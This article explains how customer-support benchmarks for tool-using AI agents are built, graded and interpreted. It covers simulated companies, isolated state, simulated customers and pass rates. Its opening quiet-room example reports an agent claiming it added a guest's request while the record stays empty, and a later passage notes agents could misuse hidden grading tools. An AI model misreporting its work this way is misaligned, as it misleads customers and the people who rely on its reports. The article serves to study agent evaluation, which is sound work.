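# Benchmarks that test tool-using AI agents in simulated customer support, and what their pass rates show

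## What these benchmarks test and what is inferred from them

Customer-support benchmarks test AI agents in a simulated company with customers, orders, support tickets and written rules. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. It looks up information, changes records and answers whoever asked for help. A grader then compares its work with a list of requirements, and one unmet requirement usually fails the whole attempt.

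Benchmark developers often read low pass rates as evidence that agents can't yet do the work. But the rates have risen quickly. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) published the first leaderboard for CoreCraft, a simulated seller of computer parts, in February 2026, when the best score was 30.8%. In late November, the best score on Surge AI's *EnterpriseBench* page was 80.5%. Whether the low scores ever supported the developers' conclusion depends on how the tests work, and a single task shows the main parts.

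### A request for a quiet room

The example comes from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a post about the company's own test system. A hotel guest writes to a travel company's support desk and asks for a quiet room on an upcoming booking. The guest doesn't give the booking reference or explain what they mean by quiet. When the agent asks, the guest gives the reference and says the room should be away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent checks the reservation and replies that it has added the request.

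The agent told the guest that it had added the special request, but the special requests field in the booking record is still empty. The guest will discover this at check-in, although the conversation alone reads as decent service.

The guest is a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. It has the reference and the preference in a private note and gives them out only when the agent asks. The agent acts on the company through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program. In each call, the agent gives the name of a tool, such as one that looks up bookings, and the details the tool needs, and the program sends back a result. In ThinkingBox and CoreCraft, these calls go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. Anthropic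 compares MCP to USB-C, where one kind of plug fits many devices. Similarly, a benchmark can use MCP to offer the same tools to any model.

The state is the contents of the company's records at a given moment. When the quiet-room task begins, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. After a correct run, the list contains the guest's preference and the ticket is solved with the right resolution. These correct final records are the task's golden state. The environment is stateful, meaning that each action changes what the agent finds later. If the agent had actually added the preference, its next lookup would have shown it.

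Microsoft's grader compares the records the agent leaves behind, not its assurances, with the golden state. The agent must also tell the guest that the preference is subject to availability. Since there are many acceptable ways to say so, a language model reads the reply and answers yes or no. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction between what an agent says and what it does, using the example of a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the seat, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

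The agent receives a policy, the company's written rules about what it may and may not do, for actions such as changing dates or waiving a fee, which may do more harm than adding a note to a booking. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on ThinkingBox, describes a travel company with a 3,684-word policy. The agent there has 38 tools, ten of which can change records, and a typical travel task takes about nine actions.

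Every attempt also has to begin from the same state. Otherwise, a preference left over from an earlier attempt could make an agent that did nothing look successful. Microsoft starts fresh copies of the tool programs for each run and loads the original records into them. CoreCraft uses a container, an isolated copy of the software and data, in which changes last for only one attempt.

Finally, each benchmark needs a harness, the program that gives the agent its instructions, carries out its tool calls, returns the results and decides when to stop, along with that program's limits and settings. For CoreCraft's launch, Surge AI, the data company that built the benchmark, used a light harness. The agent got descriptions of the tools and a prompt with its role and the company's policy, and could then take up to 1,000 tool steps within a single conversation turn. As Anthropic points out, evaluating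 "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a score applies to that combination. The same tasks can also be run in a different harness. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, adapted a benchmark by the software company ServiceNow for its own harness.

### From single function calls to simulated companies

Most earlier tests of tool use gave a model a request and a list of functions, and checked only whether it picked the right function and filled in the right details. The user's first message typically contained everything the model needed. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) reports that test cases in one well-known example, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, averaged fewer than one tool call each.

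This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can use a tool at all, but it misses many of the errors that occur in support work. Li and colleagues note, for example, that an agent can make a valid call about the wrong customer, or update a record before getting a confirmation the rules require. It can also send an acceptable reply but leave the records untouched, as in the quiet-room case.

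Three benchmarks from 2024 test different parts of customer support. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, June 2024) gives an agent tools and a policy document and has it serve simulated customers of a retail shop and an airline. In one airline task, a passenger wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids the change, so the agent has to refuse and then find a permitted alternative, which is to cancel the ticket and book another. At the end of each task, the grader checks that the database matches the only outcome that fits both the customer's wishes and the policy, and that the agent's messages contain the required information.

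ToolSandbox, which Lu and colleagues at Apple released in August, focused on tools that depend on the system's state. In its main example, a user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The message fails to send, and the agent has to work out from the error that it should turn the service on and try again. In a harder version, it must turn off low battery mode before it can turn on the service. The agent isn't told about these dependencies beforehand. ToolSandbox's test cases averaged 3.8 tool calls and almost 14 turns.

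The third benchmark, AppWorld, gave coding agents nine everyday apps with 457 functions in total. Its tests checked the final state of the apps' data, so an agent could use any method that produced the right result. They also checked for unintended changes, such as an edit to a record unrelated to the request.

Simulated workplaces appeared around the same time. TheAgentCompany, from 2024, modelled a software firm with 175 tasks, many of which involved browsing and coding. CRMArena, from 2025, used realistic customer records. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, object that CRMArena and its successor mostly graded whether the agent found the right answer, and much less whether it made the right change. The benchmarks of 2026 simulate larger companies and grade the work itself. Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM*, count three database tables and 28 tools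 in τ-bench, compared with 164 tables and 512 tools in their own environment.

Four of these newer benchmarks supply most of the evidence on support work, and they differ in how they grade. A check is one requirement that the grader marks as met or not met. A rubric is a list of checks written in ordinary language, and an LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a text meets them.

| Benchmark | Maker | Date | Tasks | Kind of grading |
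|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft | Surge AI | February 2026 | 1,000 for training and 150 held out for testing, with more added since | An LLM judge marks the agent's response against a rubric written by experts |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | ServiceNow Research | March 2026 | 1,150 | Database queries written by experts check the final state |
| ThinkingBox-Bench | Microsoft, with university researchers | August 2026 | 507 | Code checks the final state; in 30 tasks an LLM judge also checks the reply |
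| CRM-Agent-Bench | Salesforce | October 2026 | 555 | Code checks the agent's actions, their details and order, and the final state; an LLM judge checks the reply |

Only CoreCraft consists entirely of customer-support tasks. EnterpriseOps-Gym covers eight areas, including customer service, human resources and email. ThinkingBox-Bench includes help desks for a company's own employees. Customer support is the largest of the nine areas in CRM-Agent-Bench, with 125 tasks. "Support" therefore covers somewhat different work across the benchmarks.

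### From a low pass rate to "cannot do this work"

Researchers usually draw broader conclusions from pass rates. Malay and colleagues conclude from theirs that current agents are "not yet ready for autonomous enterprise deployment". Mehta and colleagues describe three kinds of failure by leading models in CoreCraft and conclude that the tasks expose "genuine capability gaps". A capability gap is an ability the work requires that the model lacks or uses unreliably. They name gaps in searching well, noticing that a list of results is incomplete, and considering all the relevant tools.

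The fullest version of this inference is in an earlier CoreCraft study, *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, by Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026). They ran models on 150 tasks, studied the failed runs and arranged the missing abilities in five levels, from basic tool use up to common sense. They then applied their findings to agents outside the simulation. A survey of 306 practitioners had found that 68% of agents in real use run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that companies allow so few steps because of real limits in what the models can do, and that the gaps found in CoreCraft help explain the practice.

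This is a long way to travel from a percentage. To get from "the model passes few tasks" to "the model cannot yet do this work", with an account of what it lacks, the argument needs five premises:

1. An agent can solve the tasks with the tools and information it has, and the grader marks the results correctly.
2. A strict pass, in which the agent meets every check, measures whether it did the job.
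3. The failures are due to the model, and not to chance or to the settings of the test.
4. The failed runs reveal which ability is missing.
5. The result carries over to real support work.

Failing the quiet-room task counts against a model only if one of its tools can write to the special-requests field and the grader would have accepted a correct entry. A grader that accepted only one exact wording might reject an agent that had done everything the guest wanted.

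The checks also have to match what counts as doing the job well. In this task they cover the booking, the ticket and the warning about availability. Someone could reasonably argue that the guest is well served even if the ticket stays open, in which case requiring every check to pass is too strict. The same rule is too lenient if the agent passes every check but asks twenty needless questions along the way.

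A failure may also reflect chance or the harness rather than the model's ability. Language models don't behave identically every time, so the same model might add the preference on its next attempt. A different harness, with clearer instructions or a higher limit on steps, might also change the result. Saying that a model "cannot" do a task it sometimes completes is too strong, unless "cannot" means "cannot dependably", and supporting that claim takes repeated attempts.

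The empty field also doesn't show why the agent failed to make the change. The agent may have forgotten to make it, tried and carried on after an error as if the call had worked, or misread the record and thought the preference was already there. A developer would fix these weaknesses in different ways. Someone has to read the transcript of the run and interpret it to decide which explanation fits.

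The last inference is from the simulation to a real hotel. The simulated guest has one goal, sticks to it and answers when asked. The inference holds only if a model's trouble with this guest predicts trouble with real guests at a support desk, with whatever supervision and safeguards the company has.

Not every conclusion depends on all five premises. A manager deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised does not need to know why it fails, because an agent that often fails is a risk whatever the reason. Malay and colleagues' verdict on deployment can likewise stand even if nobody knows which ability is missing, but it does require the simulation to resemble real work. The claim about capability gaps in CoreCraft depends heavily on reading the failed runs correctly, but it could be true of the model even if CoreCraft were not much like a real shop. Ritchie and colleagues' argument depends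 on all five premises, since it explains what companies do with agents by what the models lack.

Conclusions drawn from high scores depend on some of the same assumptions. For an 80% pass rate to show that a model can do most support work, the checks must cover the job and the simulated company must be enough like a real one.

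## How the simulated company is built

A simulated company consists of records, programs that read and change them, and tasks for an agent. Other software starts every attempt from the same state and logs what happens. Ritchie and colleagues list six components for CoreCraft: an isolated place to run, the data, the tools, the tasks with their success criteria, an interface that assigns tasks and registers their completion, and a log of everything the agent read, wrote and answered.

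The builders decide how many records an agent has to search, what the tools leave out, and which requests become tasks, and these choices affect every later score.

### A computer-parts shop in a container

Surge AI packages CoreCraft as a Docker image, a file from which the program Docker can start any number of identical containers. According to Mehta and colleagues, the image contains the company's records, the tasks with their rubrics, the prompts that explain the agent's role and the company's policies, and definitions of 23 tools. It also contains an MCP server, the program that receives and carries out the agent's tool calls.

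The records describe more than 2,500 entities, such as a customer or an order. There are 14 types: customers, orders, products, custom builds, support tickets, service-level agreements (promises about how fast the company will respond), shipping records, rules about which parts fit together, warranty policies, loyalty tiers, help articles, promotions, stock levels and company policies.

The entities refer to one another, and much of the agent's work is following these references. In one task, an employee reports that a customer's order for a gaming PC triggers compatibility warnings. The employee names the processor, the motherboard and the memory, and asks what is wrong and what the cheapest fix would be. Because no single record contains the answer, the agent has to look up the parts, apply the compatibility rules and then compare the prices of possible replacements.

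Some tools only search records, such as orders and products. Others change records, for instance by processing a return or updating a ticket's status, and one checks whether the parts of a build are compatible. The container keeps orders, tickets and inventory for the whole run. When Surge AI trained a model on CoreCraft, it ran 16 attempts at every task, each in its own container.

Mehta and colleagues call their approach task-centric: they include an entity or tool in the simulated world only if it makes the tasks more varied or more difficult. People with professional experience in the field filled in the records, within a framework that kept the relationships between records consistent. Limiting the world in this way is a sensible use of effort, since a thousand extra customers whom no task involves would add little. But because the contents were chosen to make good tests, the shop does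 not represent an average one.

### How much size matters

EnterpriseOps-Gym looks far bigger, with 164 database tables and 512 tools. Each table holds one kind of record, with one record per row. Malay and colleagues report that a task involves 3,443 rows on average, rising to more than 10,000 in areas such as customer service. The tables are also densely linked, with an average of 1.7 foreign keys each. A foreign key is a field that refers to a row in another table, such as the field in an order that identifies the customer.

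| Environment | Records | Tools | What starts afresh for each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft | More than 2,500 entities of 14 types | 23 | A container |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 164 tables in total; 3,443 rows per task on average | 512 in total; 37 to 93 in each single area | A database |
| ThinkingBox-Bench | 72 to 231 rows in each of five companies | 27 to 38 in each company | The tool programs and their records |

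These totals are hard to compare. An entity in CoreCraft may correspond to several rows in a database, and no agent in EnterpriseOps-Gym works with all 512 tools at once. In the main experiments, Malay and colleagues gave each agent only the tools its task needed. For example, an agent gets nine tools for a customer-service task that involves renaming a site, recording a server repair and extending a contract. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) also limits agents to the tools they need in its rerun of 1,117 tasks.

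A larger simulated company is also not necessarily harder for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse when Malay and colleagues added up to 15 irrelevant but plausible tools. In ThinkingBox-Bench, Li and colleagues report the lowest average pass rate, 33%, for the insurance company, which has the fewest rows, 72. The highest, 59%, is for the retailer, which has 86 rows. The insurer's policy document is more than twice as long as the retailer's, which might be part of the reason, though five companies are too few to tell.

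Large numbers of records are mostly a problem for agents that have to read them one tool result at a time. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) uses a generated financial-technology company with 250 customer accounts, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. Some of its questions required applying rules, stated in the question or a company document, to thousands of records. GPT-6 Astra answered 8 of 27 such questions when it could only call tools, and 24 when it could also write and run code. A short script can read every ticket and print only the totals.

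### One run from start to finish

Microsoft's ThinkingBox shows how the parts work together during an attempt. Microsoft describes the process in detail, and for the quiet-room request it goes as follows:

1. Load the task. The harness reads the guest's opening request, the private note for the simulated user, the records specific to this task and the checks. It combines these records with the travel company's standard ones and selects the tools for the run.
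2. Start an isolated session. A program called the Session Proxy starts a new process for each MCP server the task needs. The travel company's booking, support, customer and payment tools all belong to one server, so one process is enough.
3. Load the initial records. The proxy calls a special tool that fills the server with the prepared records.
4. Run the conversation. The agent reads the request and calls tools through the proxy, which passes each call to the process for this session. When the agent writes to the guest, the simulated user answers. The run normally ends when the agent signals that it has finished. If it never does, the harness stops the run after ten follow-up messages from the guest.
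5. Collect the changed records. A second special tool returns the effects of the agent's actions, and the harness stores them with the transcript and the tool calls.
6. Apply the checks. Code compares the records with the golden state, and an LLM judge answers the one question about the wording of the reply.
7. Destroy the session. The proxy shuts down the server's process, even if the run crashed halfway.

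The proxy is necessary because MCP standardises individual tool calls but not how a whole attempt runs from start to finish. The agent is never shown the special tools for loading and collecting records, because it might use them to restore the original records after a mistake or to read information meant only for the grader.

### What happens when attempts share records

Records left over from one attempt can let the next agent pass without doing anything. Sharing records can also make a correct run fail. Suppose agents A and B handle the quiet-room request at the same time in one database. The grader compares the complete records with the golden state, so if B opens a duplicate ticket by mistake, A fails too. In other tasks, the right action would change, because once one agent has refunded an order, it no longer qualifies for a refund and the next agent should refuse the request.

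The effect on a score can be large. If an agent adds the preference on 30% of its attempts and makes twenty attempts in a row in the same database, the preference stays in the record after the first success and every later attempt passes. The chance that attempt *n* passes is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 30% for the first attempt, 51% for the second and 66% for the third. The expected pass rate over all twenty is 88% rather than 30%.

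Li and colleagues require that two attempts share no database rows, side effects or cached tool results. They warn that otherwise pass@k (the chance that at least one of several attempts passes) and the rewards used in training can't be trusted. Their reviewers also test that every task returns to exactly the same starting state. EnterpriseOps-Gym keeps runs from affecting each other by using a new database for each one.

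The simulated date has to stay fixed as well. CoreCraft's policy allows returns within 21 days of delivery, and in one return task the current date is always December 1. If the agent used the real date, the return window would have closed long ago, so the correct answer would be different. ThinkingBox also fixes the time of each task.

Era by Eon avoids most of these problems because its agents can read the company's systems but not write to them, so nothing an agent does can affect another attempt. This also means the benchmark can test whether an agent finds the right information, but not whether it then makes the right change.

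### What the agent sees and what stays hidden

Li and colleagues also describe their environment mathematically. They specify each task as

*x* = (*b*₀, *g*, *T*, *U*, *C*)

where *b*₀ is the company's records at the start, *g* the user's goal, *T* the set of tools, *U* the simulated user's way of responding, and *C* the hidden checks.

Such a task defines a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a standard model of someone who acts step by step without seeing the whole situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the next action. The model has eight parts:

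*M* = (*S*, *A*, *O*, *P*, *Z*, *R*, *μ*, *H*)

*S*, *A* and *O* are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. *P* gives the probability of each next state after an action, and *Z* gives the probability of each observation the agent may then receive. *R* is the reward, *μ* describes the states in which a run may start, and *H* is the maximum number of steps.

The state in this model includes more than the company's records. At step *t* it is

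*s*ₜ = (*b*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *ℓ*ₜ, *q*ₜ)

with *b*ₜ for the records as they now stand, *z*ₜ for what the simulated user privately knows, *ℓ*ₜ for the log of events the checks may need, and *q*ₜ for whether the run is still active.

In the quiet-room task, *b*₀ contains the booking with its empty list, and the user's private state contains the booking reference and the wish to be away from the elevators. The agent observes neither. Its first observation, *o*₀, contains only the guest's opening message and the policy. It can now write to the guest, call a tool or end the run. If it asks for the reference, the next observation is the guest's answer. If it looks up the booking, the next observation is the booking record, and the records don't change. If it adds the preference, the tool's code changes *b*ₜ, and the agent sees the tool's result.

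The agent has to choose each action from its history alone:

*h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

The agent's history contains everything it has observed and done so far, but never the golden state or the checks. The simulated user doesn't see those either. The reward is zero until the run ends, and then one if every check passes and zero otherwise.

Every run of a task starts in the same state, *s*₀, so *μ* assigns probability 1 to *s*₀. Runs can still differ because the agent and the simulated user are both language models whose replies vary. Repeated attempts therefore test the agent in slightly different conversations.

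The notation helps show that two different states can produce the same observation. If a search returns ten orders, the company may have ten matching orders or twenty-one, and the agent can't tell which without acting again. A task that depends on the difference is fair only if the available tools let the agent tell the two cases apart.

The simulation simplifies real support work because only the agent can call tools that change ThinkingBox's records. At a real retailer, the warehouse may ship an order while a support agent is still reading the cancellation request. The simulation would not penalize an agent that checked the order once and relied on the result five minutes later.

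### How experts write and test the tasks

For EnterpriseOps-Gym, ServiceNow hired more than 160 people through Turing, a data-annotation company. The work took about four months, including a one-month pilot. The tasks cost roughly $100 each, or about $115,000 in total. Malay and colleagues call the tasks expert-curated. Specialists took part in the technical areas, such as customer service and IT, but most contributors seem to have been trained annotators with degrees in engineering or computer science.

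An annotator starts with a scenario that must meet set complexity thresholds, such as a minimum number of tools and checks. The task may allow several routes but only one correct final state. The annotator adds the records and tools the scenario needs and writes a plan that justifies each step by the request and the policy. The annotator then carries out the task by hand in the simulated company, producing a reference run with every call and response, and writes database queries that check the final state.

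One customer-service task shows how many steps a short request can require. The agent has to link a relevant help article to a support case about a storage product and assign the case to Joanne Simpson in a group called "Case Management". The reference run takes nine calls. The only relevant article is retired, and the policy allows links only to published ones. The group doesn't exist yet, and Simpson must belong to it before she can take the case. The policy also requires a case with a linked article to be moved to "pending", a step that isn't in the request.

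Several language models attempt each draft task before people review it. Malay and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, and examined the runs for missing tools, invalid records and instructions that led to unintended results. Reviewers then checked whether the task was feasible, whether the instructions were complete and whether the queries tested the right things. A reference run proves that the correct state can be reached, which must be true before anyone can draw conclusions from a low score.

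The team also used the trial runs to remove tasks that were too easy, aiming to keep only the most challenging ones. Routine requests are therefore underrepresented by design, so agents with a pass rate of 37% on the remaining tasks might handle a much larger share of a company's ordinary requests. The selection could also distort comparisons a little, because models from the same three families took part in it and later appeared in the ranking.

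Li and colleagues instead started from a confidential collection of companies' real support cases. They kept the structure of the problems and replaced all people and records with invented ones. Reviewers inspected every task and revised it only if a run revealed a defect, not because models failed it. The benchmark excludes requests with several defensible outcomes, because the grader accepts only one final state. Support staff get such requests, for example when a policy leaves room for goodwill. Li and colleagues say their 507 tasks are not a representative sample of enterprise work.

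### Tasks that nobody can complete

ServiceNow made 30 of its tasks impossible on purpose. In some, the agent lacks a tool it would need. In others, the policy forbids the request, for example because of a scheduling conflict or a rule about access to data. In the rest, something is unavailable, such as a user account that is inactive or a system that is being migrated. Each request combines three or four conditions, so the agent usually has to check several records before it can tell that the task can't be done.

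When a task is infeasible, the agent should decline it and leave no side effects. Tasks have an average of ten checks for unwanted changes. A test with only feasible tasks would reward an agent for always going ahead, which in a real company could lead to an unauthorised refund or a half-finished change that someone else has to undo. The best model in the original study declined without side effects in 53.9% of cases.

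An agent that never did anything would pass these tasks, because it would leave the records untouched. A good result on them is informative only if the agent also completes a fair share of the feasible tasks.

### Deliberate obstacles

Mehta and colleagues want CoreCraft to contain the "noise" of real enterprise data, such as conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and searches that cut off results without notice. Surge AI illustrates several such obstacles with actual tool calls. Whether they belong in a test depends on whether support staff would meet them in real software and whether the agent has a way around them.

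The best-known obstacle is the order search, which returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate whether there are more, though a list of exactly ten is a reasonable hint that some are missing. In one task, an employee wants to know which motherboard sold best over two months. A search for one of the four models returns ten orders, the earliest from November 9. To get the rest, the agent has to search again for orders before that date, and then once more. The three searches return 21 orders.

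Real software commonly limits search results, but it is less common to do so without telling the caller. Many real interfaces return a total count or a marker that a program can use to request the next page. The sample definition of a customer-search tool in Ritchie and colleagues' paper has a field for the maximum number of results but none for a page. An agent that overlooks the cut-off has made a real mistake, but a company could largely prevent it by having the tool return "showing 10 of 21", so the task measures the model together with an unhelpful tool.

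CoreCraft's search of help articles is harder to defend as realistic. It looks for the exact string the agent enters, so a search for "monitor resolution" finds nothing because the two words never appear side by side, even though each word alone leads to the right user guide. Surge AI compares this with enterprise search tools like Slack's but offers no evidence for the comparison. Most search engines treat the words separately and would have found the guide on the first try. The tool's description says that it matches substrings, so an agent can work out that it should try shorter terms, but this skill is less useful to a company whose search works normally.

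Other obstacles seem closer to everyday work. In one return request, the order details list the shipment as "delivered" but don't give the delivery date, which the agent has to look up separately in the shipping records. The shipment's identifier includes the digits 251105, which look like November 5, but the parcel arrived on November 13. Whether the customer can still return the computer on December 1 depends on which date is correct. Companies often spread information over several systems, and a human employee could also mistake those digits for the delivery date.

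The spelling of names falls somewhere in between. CoreCraft's database spells one brand "VortexLabs", while the customer writes "Vortex Labs", and a search with the space finds no products. Inconsistent spelling is ordinary in business data. A modern shop's search might tolerate the difference, but an internal database filter often wouldn't. The agent can get around the problem by searching for the product name.

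An example from EnterpriseOps-Gym looks more like an artefact of the simulation. An employee of a company called Acme asks for a change to incident INC0000004, but the lookup tool returns another company's incident, which has the same number and is in the same database. The agent can notice that the description, status and assignee are wrong, and can find the right incident with a different search. But software that serves several companies normally keeps their records apart, so most people would blame the software for this result before they blamed the agent.

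Era by Eon deals with part of this problem by imitating the interfaces of real products, including Salesforce for sales records, Zendesk for support tickets and Gong for recorded calls. The obstacles are in the content. For instance, the sales system lists "timing" as the reason a customer dropped a purchase, while on a recorded call the customer blames an outage. This conflict is believable because salespeople do pick convenient reasons from a menu. The method of planting the clue is less natural, since Gruenbaum and colleagues explain that code adds a prepared remark to an existing call. In the example they trace in full, a salesperson ends a conversation about a new deal by promising the customer a credit of up to 15%, with nothing earlier in the call leading up to it.

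## The simulated customer

The harness can restore a company's records exactly, but nobody can script the customer's replies in advance, because they depend on what the agent asks. In the quiet-room task, one agent may first ask for the booking reference, another for the guest's email address, and a third what the guest means by "quiet". A script whose second line gives the booking reference would work only if the agent had just asked for it. The scriptwriter could put every fact in the opening message, but then the test wouldn't show whether the agent notices when information is missing.

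Conversational benchmarks therefore use a language model to write the customer's replies. This model can answer unforeseen questions, but it can also make mistakes, and the grader counts those mistakes against the agent. A good agent can fail because the simulated customer withholds or invents a fact. A patient, well-organised customer can also help a weak agent pass.

### What the simulated user knows

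Li and colleagues publish the full protocol for ThinkingBox. The customer's opening request is fixed text, identical in every attempt. GPT-5.4-mini writes each later message, which is a random draw:

*u*ₜ ~ *U*( · | *g*, vis(*h*ₜ) )

Here *g* is the private note with the customer's goal and facts, *h*ₜ is the agent's history so far, and vis(*h*ₜ) is the part of that history the customer would see. The harness filters out tool calls, their results and the agent's reasoning, which leaves only the messages between the agent and the customer. The simulated customer has no tools and can't see the company's records.

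In one retail task, the note describes a shopper called Taylor Brooks who wants a paid membership for its free shipping and reward points. The note includes a name, an email address and the reason for the upgrade, which the simulated user may disclose only if the agent asks. The simulated user must stay patient and must not change its goal or switch topics. A general prompt also tells it to copy names, dates and numbers exactly, answer only the current question, and say "I don't know" if it has none of the requested information. It declines if the agent asks it to do the agent's work. It can't end the conversation, which stops when the agent ends it or after ten follow-up messages.

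A simulated hotel guest who can't see the booking can't contradict an agent that wrongly reports success. The simulated user is instructed to thank the agent if its message seems to settle the matter. Being unable to check is realistic for the hotel guest, who would discover the error at check-in, but less so for a shopper who could look up the order online.

Agents often finish without asking the user anything. In 5,843 of a sample of 15,000 ThinkingBox conversations, the simulated user never replied after the opening request.

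### From no replies to a customer with a phone

CoreCraft's published runs had no simulated user because each agent had only one conversation turn. An agent that ended its turn with a question would get no answer. This design rules out failures caused by a bad simulated user, but it can't test whether an agent gets missing information from a customer.

In τ-bench, as in ThinkingBox, the customer talks but only the agent can change the records. This setup suits refunds better than technical faults, where the agent often has to ask the customer to do something. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools. When a customer reports that mobile data has stopped working, roaming may be disabled in the company's system, the phone may be in airplane mode, or both. The agent can enable roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane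 mode.

The simulated user has 30 tools for a mock phone, half of which change the phone's state, while the agent has 13 tools for the company's systems. To create tasks, the developers wrote small faults, each with code that causes it, the actions that repair it, and a test that the repair worked. They combined these into 2,285 tasks and selected 114. The formal model treats the customer as a second player with separate actions and observations, whereas ThinkingBox treats the customer as part of the environment.

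To measure how much harder this makes the work, Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a customer. The agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools, including those on the phone. GPT-4.1's pass rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to communication and coordination. These 2025 models could evidently solve many problems that they couldn't guide a customer through, although the comparison is imperfect because the written summary also stated what would count as success.

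Agents also tended to do better when the simulated customer was a patient 41-year-old office administrator than when it was a 64-year-old retired librarian who is easily flustered by technology. When the customer had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

### Real people in the customer's place

The most direct way to test a simulated user is to replace it with a person and leave everything else unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent, always GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of the time with people. It passed more often, up to 77.8% of the time, with most of the general-purpose language models that played the customer.

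The transcripts suggest why. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, the order number. The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and, when the agent later asked which order it was, wasn't sure. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered every part of the question in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. Its conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the human. Across all tasks, 29% of the human messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15% of theirs. When something went wrong, the language models usually suggested another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

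Scores were up to 14 points higher with simulated users than with human participants, but part of that gap probably comes from the participants. They were playing a role from written instructions, and τ-bench accepts only the final state that matches those instructions. If a participant misreads them and returns the wrong item, the agent fails even if it did exactly what the participant asked. Real customers don't work from instructions, so they wouldn't cause this kind of failure. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's check to have been successful.

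In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated user, matched for difficulty. In the conversations with people, they blamed the person alone for 62% of the failures and the agent alone for 24%. In those with the simulated user, they blamed the agent for 49%. Some of the human errors, such as vague answers, are ones a support agent should be able to handle, but others happened only because the study gave people a role to play.

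The same study compared pass rates at six levels of difficulty, using 18 retail tasks and GPT-4o as the agent. With participants in the United States, the agent passed 45.2% of the time, against an average of 50% with the simulated user. The small difference hides larger ones in both directions:

| Tasks on which the agent had passed | Pass rate with US participants |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 attempts with the simulated user | 30.8% |
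| 3 of 5 attempts with the simulated user | 39.0% |

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones. The first claim is shaky because they chose the hardest tasks using the agent's results with the simulated user. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five attempts in a row. The agent would probably have done better on some of the 0% tasks in a second round with the same simulated user. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% over all retail tasks and chance would more likely have raised the result. But there were only three tasks at each level.

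A single pass rate for all human users also hides differences between groups. The agent passed 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated user predicted results less accurately for the AAVE speakers, so a benchmark score could look acceptable while some customers get worse service.

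Brief answers from users don't always lower an agent's success rate by much. In a robotics experiment in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot completed 27 of 50 tasks with a real person, whose answers averaged four words, and 29 with a simulated user, whose answers averaged thirty. The few extra failures with the real person came mostly when a short answer didn't identify the right object.

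### Customers who make a good agent fail

Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each of 200 conversations for errors by the simulated customer. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted the goal.

| Area | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
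| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

A perfect simulated user could have raised the pass rate in the airline and retail conversations by at most 12 or 13 points. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom figures to the mock phone. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the simulated user can look it up with a tool instead of working it out from a long description. The 6% figure also means that simulator errors can't explain most of the 18- and 25-point drops in telecom.

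Seshadri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reviewed failed conversations, blaming the simulated user alone for 40% of the failures. Treating every failed conversation as evidence of what the agent can't do would therefore count many of the simulated customer's mistakes against the agent.

ThinkingBox's stricter prompt should make the simulated customer less likely to make things up. To test this, Li and colleagues audited 19,390 simulated replies. Two language models labelled every reply and debated their disagreements for up to five rounds. They flagged 6.3% of the replies for contradicting the private note or the earlier conversation, or for adding an unsupported claim that could change what the agent should do.

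Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged replies without seeing the labels. Both accepted all 60 unflagged replies, but one confirmed only 32 of the flagged ones as inventions and the other only 30. If the other flags are equally unreliable, the true rate of invention is closer to 3%, though a sample of 60 can't rule out a few percent of missed inventions among the unflagged replies. The audit also didn't test for withholding, such as a simulated user answering "I don't know" when the answer is in its note, which might cause just as much trouble.

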